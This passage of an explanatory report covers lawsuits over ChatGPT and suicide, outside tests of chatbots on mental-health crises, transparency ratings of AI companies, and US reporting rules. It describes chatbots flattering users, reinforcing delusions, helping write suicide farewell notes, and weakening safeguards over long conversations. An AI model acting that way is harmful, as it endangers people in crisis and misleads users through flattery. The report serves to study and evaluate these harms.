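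On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', according to *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (Daily Journal, 2026). The court's list includes cases from San Francisco, San Diego, Alameda and Los Angeles (Superior Court of California, 2026). By July there were about two dozen cases, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). The judge was still planning how to proceed, and the litigation could last for years.

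Publicity brings families to lawyers, so the growing number of cases isn't evidence that harm is becoming more common. For outsiders, the most useful part of the lawsuits may be discovery, when each side has to give the other relevant documents. The plaintiffs can ask when OpenAI first tested long conversations or counted users in crisis. The public may not see the answers unless the lawyers file them in open court.

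### When OpenAI knew and when the public learned

| Risk or warning | Known inside OpenAI | When the public learned | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional attachment to chatbots | 2020, among Replika's users | First study of ChatGPT users in March 2025 | Strong for Replika, from named former employees |
| Sycophancy in the April 2025 update | Before the release | Users noticed within days; OpenAI explained on 29 April and 2 May | Strong on the testers' doubts, which OpenAI confirmed; the details come from anonymous employees |
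| Delusional conversations | March 2025 | General warning about mental health on 2 May; rates on 27 October 2025 | Strong, because Kwon confirmed the emails |
| Weaker safeguards in long conversations | Unknown | 26 August 2025 | Strong for the disclosure, but OpenAI gave no date for its discovery |
| Advisers' objection to adult mode | By February 2026 | Press reports in March 2026 | Fairly strong, from anonymous sources in two newspapers |

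The five-year gap in the first row is the longest, but it overstates the delay because OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until late 2022. The seven months between the emails about delusions and the published rates are harder to excuse. OpenAI needed some of that time to define the signs and build software to find them, but it could have told users sooner that it had received such emails and was looking into them.

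The unknown date in the fourth row could change how OpenAI's conduct looks more than any of the others. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. If its staff discovered this only that summer, the company told the public fairly quickly. If they knew before Adam Raine began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025, the company left him and his parents without a warning that might have mattered.

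## Testing the products from outside

Outsiders can find out how a chatbot behaves by talking to it, even if they may never learn when OpenAI's staff discovered a problem. Several research groups tested chatbots this way on a large scale in 2026, though according to Brundage (2026), third parties scrutinize AI systems less rigorously than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

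On 31 August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a test that covered more models than any of the others. Three of the companies whose models it tested cooperated.

### How Transluce ran its test

Transluce created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and designed many of them to be difficult cases. Each one talked with the chatbots, and automated judges checked the transcripts for 14 behaviours. More than 30 clinical experts, from organisations such as the American Psychological Association and Crisis Text Line, helped define the behaviours and check that they made clinical sense. Clinicians understand well how seven of these behaviours affect people in crisis. The other seven are more exploratory, so a high rate for one of them is concerning but doesn't prove harm.

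The test produced more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of models from eight developers. If Transluce divided the conversations evenly, each version had about 650, or roughly four with each simulated user. The conversations contain over a million messages, or about 20 per conversation, ten from each side.

Testing every model with the same simulated users allows a fairer comparison than real traffic, where no two people have the same conversation. But repeated runs with the same character provide no information about people unlike that character, so the results depend much more on how realistic the 157 characters are than on the number of conversations. Transluce checked the characters and the judges with human labelling, automated diagnostics and data about real conversations.

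### Fewer reinforced delusions, but help with farewell notes

The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for the older GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often helped users reach human support.

Like OpenAI, Transluce tested models on conversations designed to be hard, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. But the rates varied widely among the newest models, so the choice of chatbot could matter a great deal for someone becoming manic.

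Most of the remaining problems appeared when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with creative writing when the details suggested it was about the user's own suicide, and a few helped write farewell notes. Suppose a woman says she has stopped making plans and her family would manage better without her, then asks for a poem to leave for her children. A model might write the poem without responding to the signs that she may be suicidal.

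A blanket refusal would also cause harm, because it would turn away novelists and people grieving for someone who died by suicide. Transluce calls this kind of writing a grey area. Its chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that while she was working on the evaluation, a friend showed her fiction that Claude had been writing about the friend's own suicide, which included a prediction of how Schwettmann might react.

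Companies can easily miss such cases in their own counts. Anthropic's June 2025 study left out requests for written content, so it could have missed a farewell note disguised as a writing exercise.

Chatbots also increasingly give help and harmful material in the same reply, according to Axios (2026). A model may urge the user to seek support and then supply the farewell note anyway. This is an improvement on older models, which more often gave the harmful material without expressing any concern. But a test that only checks whether a reply mentions a hotline would give the mixed reply full marks.

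### Why testing the app matters

Outside researchers usually test models through an API, the interface that developers use to build a model into their own software. The results might be a poor guide to how the app behaves, because safeguards and memory also affect its replies.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce privileged access to compare their apps with their APIs. Transluce found that, apart from their crisis banners, the apps were not generally safer. If this holds for future models, researchers with small budgets, such as a university team, can learn a fair amount about ChatGPT through the API without OpenAI's cooperation. The finding is also unfavorable to the companies, which have often pointed to the layers of protection around their models.

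Transluce could not make this comparison for GPT-4o and other models of its generation because the companies no longer offered them in their apps. The figures of 69% to 82% come from the API alone, and the ChatGPT app that people used in spring 2025 may have behaved better or worse.

### What the companies supplied and what they kept

OpenAI and Anthropic scanned a week of users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns from them, but not the conversations themselves. Transluce used the patterns to make its simulated users talk more like real ones.

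Transluce then published two datasets. MHUsage describes how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health, in a form intended to protect their privacy. SimMH-Chat contains the 50,000 simulated conversations, more than a million verdicts from the judges, the descriptions of the simulated users and the criteria for each behaviour. A psychiatrist who doubts a verdict can read the conversation behind it, which nobody outside OpenAI can do for the scores in its system cards.

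As with MentalHealthBench, developers can train on this test because it is public, so a later model's high score may not mean it is safer.

Transluce also published a template of the legal agreements it signed with the three companies, and a disclosure of the conditions that might have affected its independence. The disclosure follows AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Few academic partnerships with AI companies are this open about their terms. An agreement of this kind can limit an evaluator's independence if it lets the company delay publication, remove material from the report, or end the access early. The template shows the common terms, but a company could have negotiated an exception.

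This arrangement let outsiders base their simulations on real use and test the apps, but it left the most valuable evidence with the companies. The companies searched their own logs, so if their software overlooks people who hint at suicide without naming it, the patterns they found will leave those people out too. One week of chats also can't show whether someone is becoming dependent over several months. And Transluce could not verify OpenAI's estimates of improvement in real conversations without access to those conversations.

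The three companies also cooperated voluntarily and can decline next time. Transluce describes no similar arrangement with Meta, SpaceXAI or the other developers in its test. A policy paper from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, recommends requiring developers to provide an API for the models that users talk to. It also recommends naming a trusted third party to evaluate mental health chatbots. Neither measure would by itself give outsiders access to the conversation logs.

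### Recognising a crisis without acting on it

Other groups have tested models without special access. *DistressBench*, by Rein, Oathout and colleagues at Scale AI (2026), examines what a model does after it detects that someone is in danger. Scale AI produces training data and tests for AI developers.

Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations in English, covering 23 kinds of suicidal or self-harm crisis. They set 6 to 20 criteria for each conversation and gave more weight to the important ones. A language model drafted the criteria from the clinicians' notes, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafts and added 1,731 criteria of their own. Three AI judges decided by majority whether a reply met each criterion.

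The best of 25 models met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71.4%. The main finding was that in 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still missed at least one step the clinician wanted for getting the person help, such as naming a particular crisis service.

Most of the replies with this gap still offered some way to reach a human being. About 18% offered none in the final reply, and 5.5% came from conversations where the model had never offered one. These are about 6% and 2% of all the conversations in which models fully recognised the crisis. This is still a serious failure for the people concerned, but it is much rarer than a reader might assume from the headline number.

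The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content and 98.2% of those for not moralising, but only 46.0% of those for de-escalation (helping to calm the situation). The strongest model met 74.6% of the de-escalation criteria, so Rein and colleagues reasonably conclude that the other developers could do better with existing technology.

A language model drafted example answers with access to the criteria, and clinicians then revised them. The revised answers scored 98.7%, which mostly shows that a single reply can satisfy the criteria. The score is weak evidence of how well a clinician would answer on the spot.

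The test's main limit is that its conversations are short. Of the 419 that go beyond one exchange, 416 have exactly three messages from the user. The user's messages are also fixed, and the judges score only the last reply. A model that gives a hotline number only in its first reply can therefore lose marks for omitting it from the last. The rankings also depend on how long the replies are. Rein and colleagues found only weak evidence that their score matches clinicians' overall view of whether a reply is adequate.

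Meta, whose Muse Spark 1.2 came first, bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025, which creates a possible conflict of interest. But Meta also made Llama 4 Maverick, which came last with 41.2%, and a panel with none of the same judges produced almost the same ranking, so biased judging probably doesn't explain Muse Spark's lead. Llama 4 Maverick was also one of the three judges. It often failed to register a crisis in its own replies, but it belonged to the panel that agreed best with clinicians, probably because checking whether a reply contains a hotline is easier than offering one unprompted.

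The MIT Media Lab, which ran the 28-day trial of ChatGPT, also helped build a much broader test. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, collects 809 measures of how a model might help or harm people, in areas from friendship and learning to privacy and money. The researchers ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models. The models showed desirable behaviours in 68.7% of the evaluations but avoided undesirable ones in only 53.1%.

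This result differs from that of DistressBench, where models were good at avoiding harm, mainly because the two tests define harm differently. DistressBench counts content that could make a suicidal crisis worse. In ImpactBench, a model can also lose marks for doing a student's work for her. Learning was the weakest area in ImpactBench, with models avoiding undesirable behaviour only 16.3% of the time, while emotional support was among their common strengths.

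ImpactBench's breadth is also its chief limitation. It works out at six conversations per measure for each model, which is too few to show much about one behaviour in one model. The overall score averages very different measures, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that rankings changed with the weights they gave to each. For someone worried about a depressed brother, the emotional health measures are more useful than the overall score. The judge also made some mistakes, agreeing with the majority of experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

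### Replaying conversations that went wrong

When clinicians or language models invent a person in crisis, they may miss some of what real people say. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took its user messages from real transcripts provided by 18 people who had reported psychological harm after long chatbot use. Allan Brooks, whose conversations Steven Adler had analysed, helped the researchers find participants.

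The researchers selected stretches of up to 20 messages in which the original chatbot, usually GPT-4o, had behaved badly. They gave each model the conversation up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then checked the reply for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion or claiming romantic feelings for the user. For the next reply, the researchers returned to the original transcript, so each model always continued from the original chatbot's messages rather than its own.

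| Replies | Delusional behaviour | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% | 62.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% | About 21% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | About 21% |

Choosing GPT-4o as the starting point makes the improvement in the table look larger. Delusional behaviour fell by 69% from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, but by only 52% from the older GPT-4 Turbo. Sycophancy fell a lot after GPT-4o, but only to about its level in GPT-4 Turbo. Some of the improvement since 2025 therefore seems to reflect how unusually flattering GPT-4o was.

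GPT-4o's new replies were also much better than the original ones, most of which it had written itself. The conversations were chosen for their bad replies, which probably explains part of the improvement, as it may in OpenAI's own tests. But Moore and colleagues think the original app's system prompt, its memory or a different version of the model may also have made the original replies worse. If so, tests through the API make GPT-4o look safer than it was for people who used the app.

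The most useful result is that, when users expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% with the usual short history to 41.1% with 350 earlier messages added. OpenAI had admitted this weakness in long conversations but gave no figures. The result is independent evidence that length matters and gives a rough idea of how much.

Moore and colleagues tried to separate the effect of conversation length from that of earlier bad replies. For GPT-5.4, each additional 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about the same amount. They found no clear effect of length on sycophancy.

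The test uses conversations from only 18 people, so its results may largely reflect what happened to them. Some supplied just three stretches of conversation, while one supplied 99. The researchers repeated the main comparisons with each person left out in turn, and none of the differences reversed, so no single person explains them. This check can't show whether the results hold for people whose delusions are unlike those of all 18. The judge also matched human labels only 77.9% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

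The project received money from Google and from OpenAI's mental health grants, the programme that UC Riverside's education school called "grantwashing". The researchers still published results unflattering to both companies, which counts against the idea that the grants buy silence. But Moore and colleagues wrote that they had too few transcripts and asked organisations with more to run the same kind of test, which OpenAI could do because it has more conversations than anyone.

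### Testing teenagers' accounts

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, has tested chatbots through accounts set up for teenagers, with the companies' protections switched on. In a project with Stanford's Brainstorm lab, it tested ChatGPT with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI on 13 common conditions, including anxiety, depression and ADHD. The tests included a pass-or-fail check of "duty of care", which covered whether the replies took into account that the person might be in danger.

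Testing a teenager's account is more relevant to parents than testing a model through an API, because the account includes whatever the company does differently for users it believes to be minors. But this project used models from 2025, so it can't show whether the separate version of ChatGPT that OpenAI introduced for teenagers in August 2026 is safer.

Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* examined specialised products and found that human involvement was often the best protection. Two apps that schools provide, Sonar and Alongside, got lower risk ratings than apps sold directly to consumers. The assessment attributes this to how the school apps involve people and professional care, not to better technology. When researchers simulated a crisis in each school app, someone called the test account's guardian and notified the school.

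ChatGPT's teen version, by contrast, failed to alert the parent in Fowler's test. A school app has a designated adult to contact and staff to make the call. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, so the company would struggle to copy that arrangement. Sending parents the alert it has promised is a much smaller task, and a tester can check for the alert without the company's help.

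### Do outsiders confirm the companies' claims?

Outside tests mostly agree with the companies about the direction of change. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that their newer models are less likely to reinforce delusions. Transluce found the same using its own simulated users and judges, and Moore and colleagues found it for OpenAI's models using real transcripts. OpenAI told Axios that the Transluce report "shows encouraging progress" by its own models and those of other labs, which is fair with respect to explicit encouragement and delusions.

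The outside results are less favorable on whether models give enough help. A reply that says "I'm sorry you're going through this" and stops there would probably pass OpenAI's main test, but would fail several DistressBench criteria. A company can therefore truthfully report that more than 90% of replies are safe while clinicians find that most models do too little to calm people down. OpenAI's own MentalHealthBench, which also gives credit for helpful answers, is closer to the outside tests.

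The numbers also differ because the tests put models in different situations.

| Test | Who supplies the user's messages | Length | What the judges score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | A simulated user, who reacts to the chatbot | About 20 messages | Behaviour during the conversation |
| Rein and colleagues | Clinicians, in advance | Usually one or three messages from the user | The last reply |
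| Moore and colleagues | Real people who reported harm | Up to 20 messages, with longer histories in a separate test | Each new reply |
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | A simulated user | Several exchanges | Behaviour during the conversation |

GPT-4o's measured failure rate can depend heavily on how a test is designed. Transluce placed it in a group of models that reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of conversations. If one bad reply out of ten is enough for a conversation to count, and bad replies occur at random, a model could reach those rates by failing in only 11% to 16% of its replies. Yet Moore and colleagues found delusional behaviour in 50.3% of GPT-4o's replies. They had the model continue conversations that had already gone wrong, while Transluce's simulated users started new ones. Both results could be accurate, but neither estimates how often these failures occur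 in ordinary ChatGPT use.

Despite these differences, the tests all show that models handle obvious danger much better than danger that is implied or builds up slowly. In May 2026, Axios reported the same pattern in tests by Mpathic, a Seattle company that tested six models on suicide using 300 role plays by 50 clinicians, each lasting 10 to 15 turns. The leading chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers, but they struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation. Invented users, clinicians' scripts and real transcripts are unlikely to all mislead researchers in the same direction.

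Emotional dependence is harder to check from outside. A simulated user can't become lonelier, and 20 messages are too few for a habit to form. Rein and colleagues also collected 20 longer conversations, of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to draw out bad behaviour from one of Google's smaller models. The testers reported problems with emotional dependence in ten of these conversations. This shows that such problems can occur, but not how often they do or whether other models have them.

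Outside tests also lag behind product launches. The Transluce evaluation covered models released no later than July 2026, so it could not check the drop in the self-harm score that OpenAI reported for its 6 August update. It also did not include Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. Transluce plans to release its testing tools by the end of 2026, according to Axios. Other researchers could then run the same simulated users on a new model the week it comes out.

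## Rating companies on transparency

Ratings compare what companies disclose and how they manage risk, rather than testing how their chatbots behave. Two large ones cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Neither has an indicator named for emotional dependence or sycophancy, so a company can get a good grade while publishing almost nothing about psychological risk.

### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

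A foundation model is a general-purpose model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, on which companies build products. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and the MIT Media Lab have rated the developers of these models on transparency since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover the data, labour and computing power used to build a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company responds to problems.

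Each indicator earns one point or none. The researchers specify what a company must publish to earn the point and give an example of a good enough answer. They then invite companies to report on themselves, and seven did so in 2025, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. According to Stanford CRFM's official summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of invited companies that agreed fell from 74% to 30% in a year. The researchers wrote reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI, using public documents and an AI agent that searched for anything they had missed.

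Two people independently scored every answer. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then dispute their scores or supply more information, which raised the average by almost ten points.

The scorers judged companies' answers for themselves. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* contains OpenAI's answers and the scorers' decisions. OpenAI argued that it had released software that anyone could use to reproduce its public benchmark results. The scorers gave it no point for reproducible risk tests because the software did not seem to cover some of those tests.

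### The 2025 scores

The average was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. (One passage in the paper gives Anthropic 43, but the published average only works out with 46.)

The drop in the average overstates how much more secretive companies had become. Four of the 13 companies were new to the index and averaged only 21.5. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell by five or six points. The researchers had also replaced 55 of the 100 indicators and made others stricter, so a company could publish as much as before and still lose points.

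Some companies disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024. In 2024, OpenAI described how it detects people who break its usage rules and when it bans them, but it gave far less detail for o3, the model the researchers rated in 2025. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points in the same year it began publishing studies and estimates of psychological risk.

Wan and colleagues expect new European rules to improve scores in a 2026 edition, but it is unclear whether that edition has come out.

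Companies disclosed especially little about what happens after a model's release. On average, they earned 25% of the points for usage data and 29% of those for impact. The seven impact indicators have little to do with harm to users, and a company could earn all seven points without studying whether its users were lonely. The indicators cover which products use the model, how many people use those products, which businesses and governments are customers, and whether the developer has assessed the model's benefits.

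### Where psychological risk could earn a point

Psychological risks would most obviously appear under the "risks taxonomy" indicator, which requires a complete list of the risks that a company considered while developing its model. OpenAI cited its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks that has three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The scorers awarded the point, although the list did not include emotional reliance, psychosis, or self-harm.

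The list was incomplete by OpenAI's own account. In its answer on the next indicator, risk evaluation, the company mentioned tests for harassment, violence, bias and made-up facts. A stricter scorer could have withheld the point for the taxonomy.

The rule for risk evaluation also discourages long lists of risks. A company earns the point by publishing clear tests of most of the risks it has listed. A company that lists three risks and has published clear tests of two earns the point. If it then adds emotional dependence and delusions without testing them, it loses the point because it has tested only two of five.

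OpenAI also relied on the Preparedness Framework to explain its risk classification in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), part of a voluntary reporting scheme. OpenAI published the report nine days before it began rolling out the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most developers scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks because their frameworks, like OpenAI's, concentrate on categories chosen in advance, such as weapons and cyberattacks. A developer with a good process for spotting new risks might have responded to the strange emails that OpenAI received in March 2025 by counting similar cases.

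One indicator on usage data gives companies points for releasing a representative, anonymised dataset that sorts users' requests into categories. If emotional support were one of the categories, the data could show how common such requests are, though not how many people are in crisis. Anthropic earned three of the five points for usage data and OpenAI one. Wan and colleagues call Anthropic a leader in this area, partly because it published findings from a million consumer conversations.

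The index's indicators for incident reporting, one for security incidents and one for misuse, are poorly suited to psychological harm. The problem with OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT involved neither, since nobody had broken into the company's systems and users were mostly asking ordinary questions. OpenAI's account of what went wrong is among the most informative documents any developer has published about psychological risk, but it doesn't clearly belong under either indicator.

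Wan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that OpenAI disclosed significantly more than Anthropic about some subjects that no indicator covers, such as mental health after release. However, this omission did not change which company ranked higher. If the index had included five more indicators on mental health, and OpenAI had scored all five points and Anthropic none, Anthropic would still have led by six points.

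### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The index grades nine companies on safety in general, with transparency as one part, using 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, news reports, outside benchmarks and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts then gave grades from A to F in the domains they knew about. They could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades.

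| Company | Overall | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | D |
| xAI | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | D- |

OpenAI's overall grade is C in the institute's table but C+ in its text. The underlying score is 2.28, just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+.

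The current harms domain has nine indicators. Four are sets of safety benchmarks, and three cover watermarks, privacy and whether users can remove a model's safeguards. The institute added the other two, on military use and major safety incidents, in this edition.

MASK, which measures whether pressure can make a model lie, is probably the closest of the benchmarks to a test of sycophancy. Lower scores are better, and OpenAI's model (9.9) and Anthropic's (17.1) did far better than Google's (53.8). A model that resists pressure may be less likely to give in when a user insists that his neighbours are spying on him. But MASK doesn't measure risks that can arise without lying, such as a chatbot keeping a lonely user talking until four in the morning.

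### How the index records chatbot deaths and sycophancy

The indicator for major incidents covers publicly reported cases of serious actual or potential harm and each company's response. The entries for OpenAI and Google include lawsuits over users' deaths, which allege but do not prove that a chatbot was responsible. Anthropic's entry covers a cyberattack carried out using Claude and the model's alleged role in an air strike, but nothing about users' mental health.

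OpenAI's entry presents its handling of sycophancy as a success. In its survey response, OpenAI cited its withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update as proof that it can quickly restore an older model, and the institute included this under the company's response to incidents. The entry omits that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and that it overruled its expert testers. An expert who knew the episode only from this entry could easily give OpenAI credit for it.

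The entries also don't account for how many people use each product. ChatGPT has so many users that it would probably be linked to more deaths than a small rival even if it were safer per user. Dividing by the number of users would help, but only if companies published comparable figures for users and incidents.

The institute doesn't grade Character.AI or Replika, two of the best-known companion apps, because it mainly selects companies with the most capable models. Google's entry includes lawsuits over Character.AI's chatbots. Google rehired Character.AI's founders, but it says that the company is separate and ran its own models.

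The experts decide how much the incidents affect a company's grade. With equal weights, this indicator would make up one ninth of one domain, or 1/54 of the overall grade. Falling from A+ to F on it would then lower a company's overall grade by only 0.08 points, while the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is 0.38. The experts may have given it more weight, since the institute reports that real-world harms lowered the grades of companies with strong benchmark results.

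### What the two ratings leave out

The table shows the closest match in each rating to the five questions that readers can ask about a disclosure.

| Question | Transparency Index | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|
| What does use do to people? | Assessment of benefits | Human uplift trials |
| How many people are affected? | Classification of usage data | None |
| How does the model behave? | Risk evaluation | Safety benchmarks |
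| What went wrong? | Security and misuse incidents | Major safety incidents |
| Can outsiders check? | Reproducible risk tests | Independent review of safety tests |

The matches for studies of people are especially poor. Human uplift trials are controlled experiments, but they measure whether AI makes people better at harming others, for example by helping a novice produce a pathogen. A company would earn no points under either rating for running a trial of loneliness like the one by OpenAI and MIT, and none specifically for estimating how many of its users show signs of psychosis.

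A company can earn every point for risks in the Transparency Index with little evidence on psychological risk. IBM did so with results on explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal data. None of these categories is specifically about dependence, delusions or sycophancy.

In IBM's defence, it sells its models to businesses, and few people confide in them. An index with 100 indicators can't have a separate one for every risk, and a general indicator stays relevant longer than one written for a current concern. But the researchers did include separate indicators on energy, carbon emissions and water. They could add one on users' mental health and apply it only to companies with consumer chatbots.

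The AI Safety Index is more flexible because its experts can consider harms that no indicator covers. One expert criticised companies' narrow definition of dangerous capabilities as "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". Another suggested that psychosis and suicide can result from a model being too willing to please. But the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether these concerns changed any company's grade.

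### Do ratings reward paperwork?

Both ratings depend heavily on what companies write about themselves. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. Its scoring also includes whether a company submitted a G7 report like OpenAI's and whether the company answered the institute's own survey.

A company's survey answer can also be true but omit the most important fact. OpenAI used the survey's box for additional comments to describe its mental health tests, its research grants and its council of well-being advisers, which it said it consults. It did not mention there that the advisers had reportedly all opposed its plan for erotic content. An expert would need to have followed the news to know that OpenAI had not taken the council's advice.

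The raters make mistakes too. The institute dates the Raines' lawsuit to 2026, although the family filed it in August 2025. That error is harmless, but readers should check the evidence behind a grade before relying on it.

The usual reply is that outsiders can't check a claim until a company has written it down. Because OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, for instance, outsiders can ask whether it did. The raters also don't rely on companies' claims alone. The AI Safety Index includes outside benchmarks, and the scorers of the Transparency Index rejected many of OpenAI's answers as too vague. These replies are convincing for test scores, which outsiders can often try to reproduce, but less so for a count of users in crisis, because only the company has the conversations.

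It is also unknown whether companies with better ratings have healthier users, since the *International AI Safety Report* found no clear evidence either way on whether chatbots cause mental illness. A grade for "current harms" is therefore a judgment about a company's record, safeguards and benchmark results, not an estimate of how many people its chatbot has hurt. The institute warns that this domain probably understates the harm, because psychosis and self-harm are hard to measure and to attribute to a product. It plans to cover them better in future.

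The same lack of evidence is a good reason to rate transparency. If ratings led companies to share more data, researchers could begin to find out how much harm there is.

### Does disclosure pay?

Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Their explanation is that good capability scores help sell a product, while evidence of risk could increase a company's liability and the likelihood of lawsuits.

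Psychological risk illustrates this problem. After seeing the headlines about OpenAI's October 2025 estimates, a manager at a company that had published no count could reasonably conclude that counting would bring bad press, give lawyers something to quote, and do nothing for the company's score in either rating.

Disclosing little also has disadvantages for a company. xAI came joint last in the Transparency Index and failed the AI Safety Index. Ratings can also include failures that a company didn't disclose. Meta's entry on companion chatbots came from court filings, and xAI's entry on sexualised images came from journalists and outside researchers. A company that knew of a danger and hid it may look much worse in court than one that warned its users.

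In the Transparency Index, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid very low rankings but have little reason to be highly transparent. Emotional dependence rarely causes a public incident, so a company that says nothing about it risks very little.

The Transparency Index could change this more easily than the AI Safety Index, because its scorers reward a company for publishing a figure even if the figure is bad. A new indicator could give a point for estimating the share of users who show signs of crisis or dependence, if the company also published its definitions, sampling method and error rates. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates would not have earned that point, because the company left out its error rates. OpenAI could earn it by publishing them, but a competitor would first have to estimate how many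 of its users show these signs.

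## What the law makes companies report

As of December 2026, none of the main chatbot laws in the United States or the European Union clearly requires a company to publish how many of its users show signs of psychosis, suicidal intent or emotional dependence. OpenAI published its October 2025 estimates voluntarily.

Existing rules impose four kinds of duty, and they differ a great deal in what the public gets to see.

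| Duty | Example | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a regulator in confidence | The Federal Trade Commission's orders of September 2025 | Combined or anonymous findings, once the regulator publishes them |
| Report to an agency | California's annual reports on crisis referrals, from 2027 | Whatever the agency posts |
| Publish to everyone | California's crisis protocols | Everything the company has to publish |
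| Tell the user | New York's reminders that a chatbot isn't human | The reminder, but nothing about other users |

### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor their chatbots' harmful effects on children and teenagers. The FTC (2025) listed Alphabet (Google's parent company), Character Technologies (maker of Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. Anthropic, Microsoft and the maker of Replika were not on the list.

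The agency used its 6(b) authority, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Companies have to answer, and an official at each one must swear to the answers. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* covers far more than any company has disclosed voluntarily, including:

- every assessment of negative effects, before and after release, with the measures and thresholds the company used
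- all research on a possible link between the product and harm, including A/B tests, with its dates, findings, and the number and ages of the people studied
- safeguards that the company considered or tested but rejected, and why
- monthly numbers of complaints, including those suggesting that a minor has suffered harm
- documents about concerns raised by the company's own employees
- internal figures on how often, how long and at what time of day minors use the product

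The companies' answers to the FTC could settle some questions that outsiders can't. For example, if OpenAI studied how its safeguards weaken in long conversations, the order requires it to say when the study began and ended. But a company only has to hand over information it has, so one that never checked whether teenagers were becoming dependent on its chatbot can truthfully say it has no such research.

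The public has seen the FTC's questions but not the companies' answers. In June 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026), a news service that covers regulation, that data was arriving and that he expected to release a report "sometime next year". That would be fast, since these studies usually take about five years. The FTC will report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymously, so readers may learn that some companies found evidence of harm without learning which ones.

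The inquiry focuses on children, although the order also asks for many figures on all users. In February 2026, Senators Scott and Gillibrand (2026), who lead the Senate's committee on aging, raised concerns with the FTC about older adults and people with disabilities. The order's oldest age group is 25 and over, so its figures by age won't show whether chatbots affect 80-year-olds differently from 30-year-olds.

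### California: SB 243

California's companion chatbot law comes closest to requiring companies to publish figures on users in crisis. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help, as well as some video game characters and voice-controlled speakers.

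The definition seems to cover ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because it depends on what a chatbot can do rather than how the company markets it. A company could still dispute this. A California Legislature analysis of the bill contrasted general-use models such as ChatGPT and Gemini with Replika and Character.AI, which their makers explicitly market as companions. JCOTS noted that the law's long list of exemptions may exclude mainstream chatbots.

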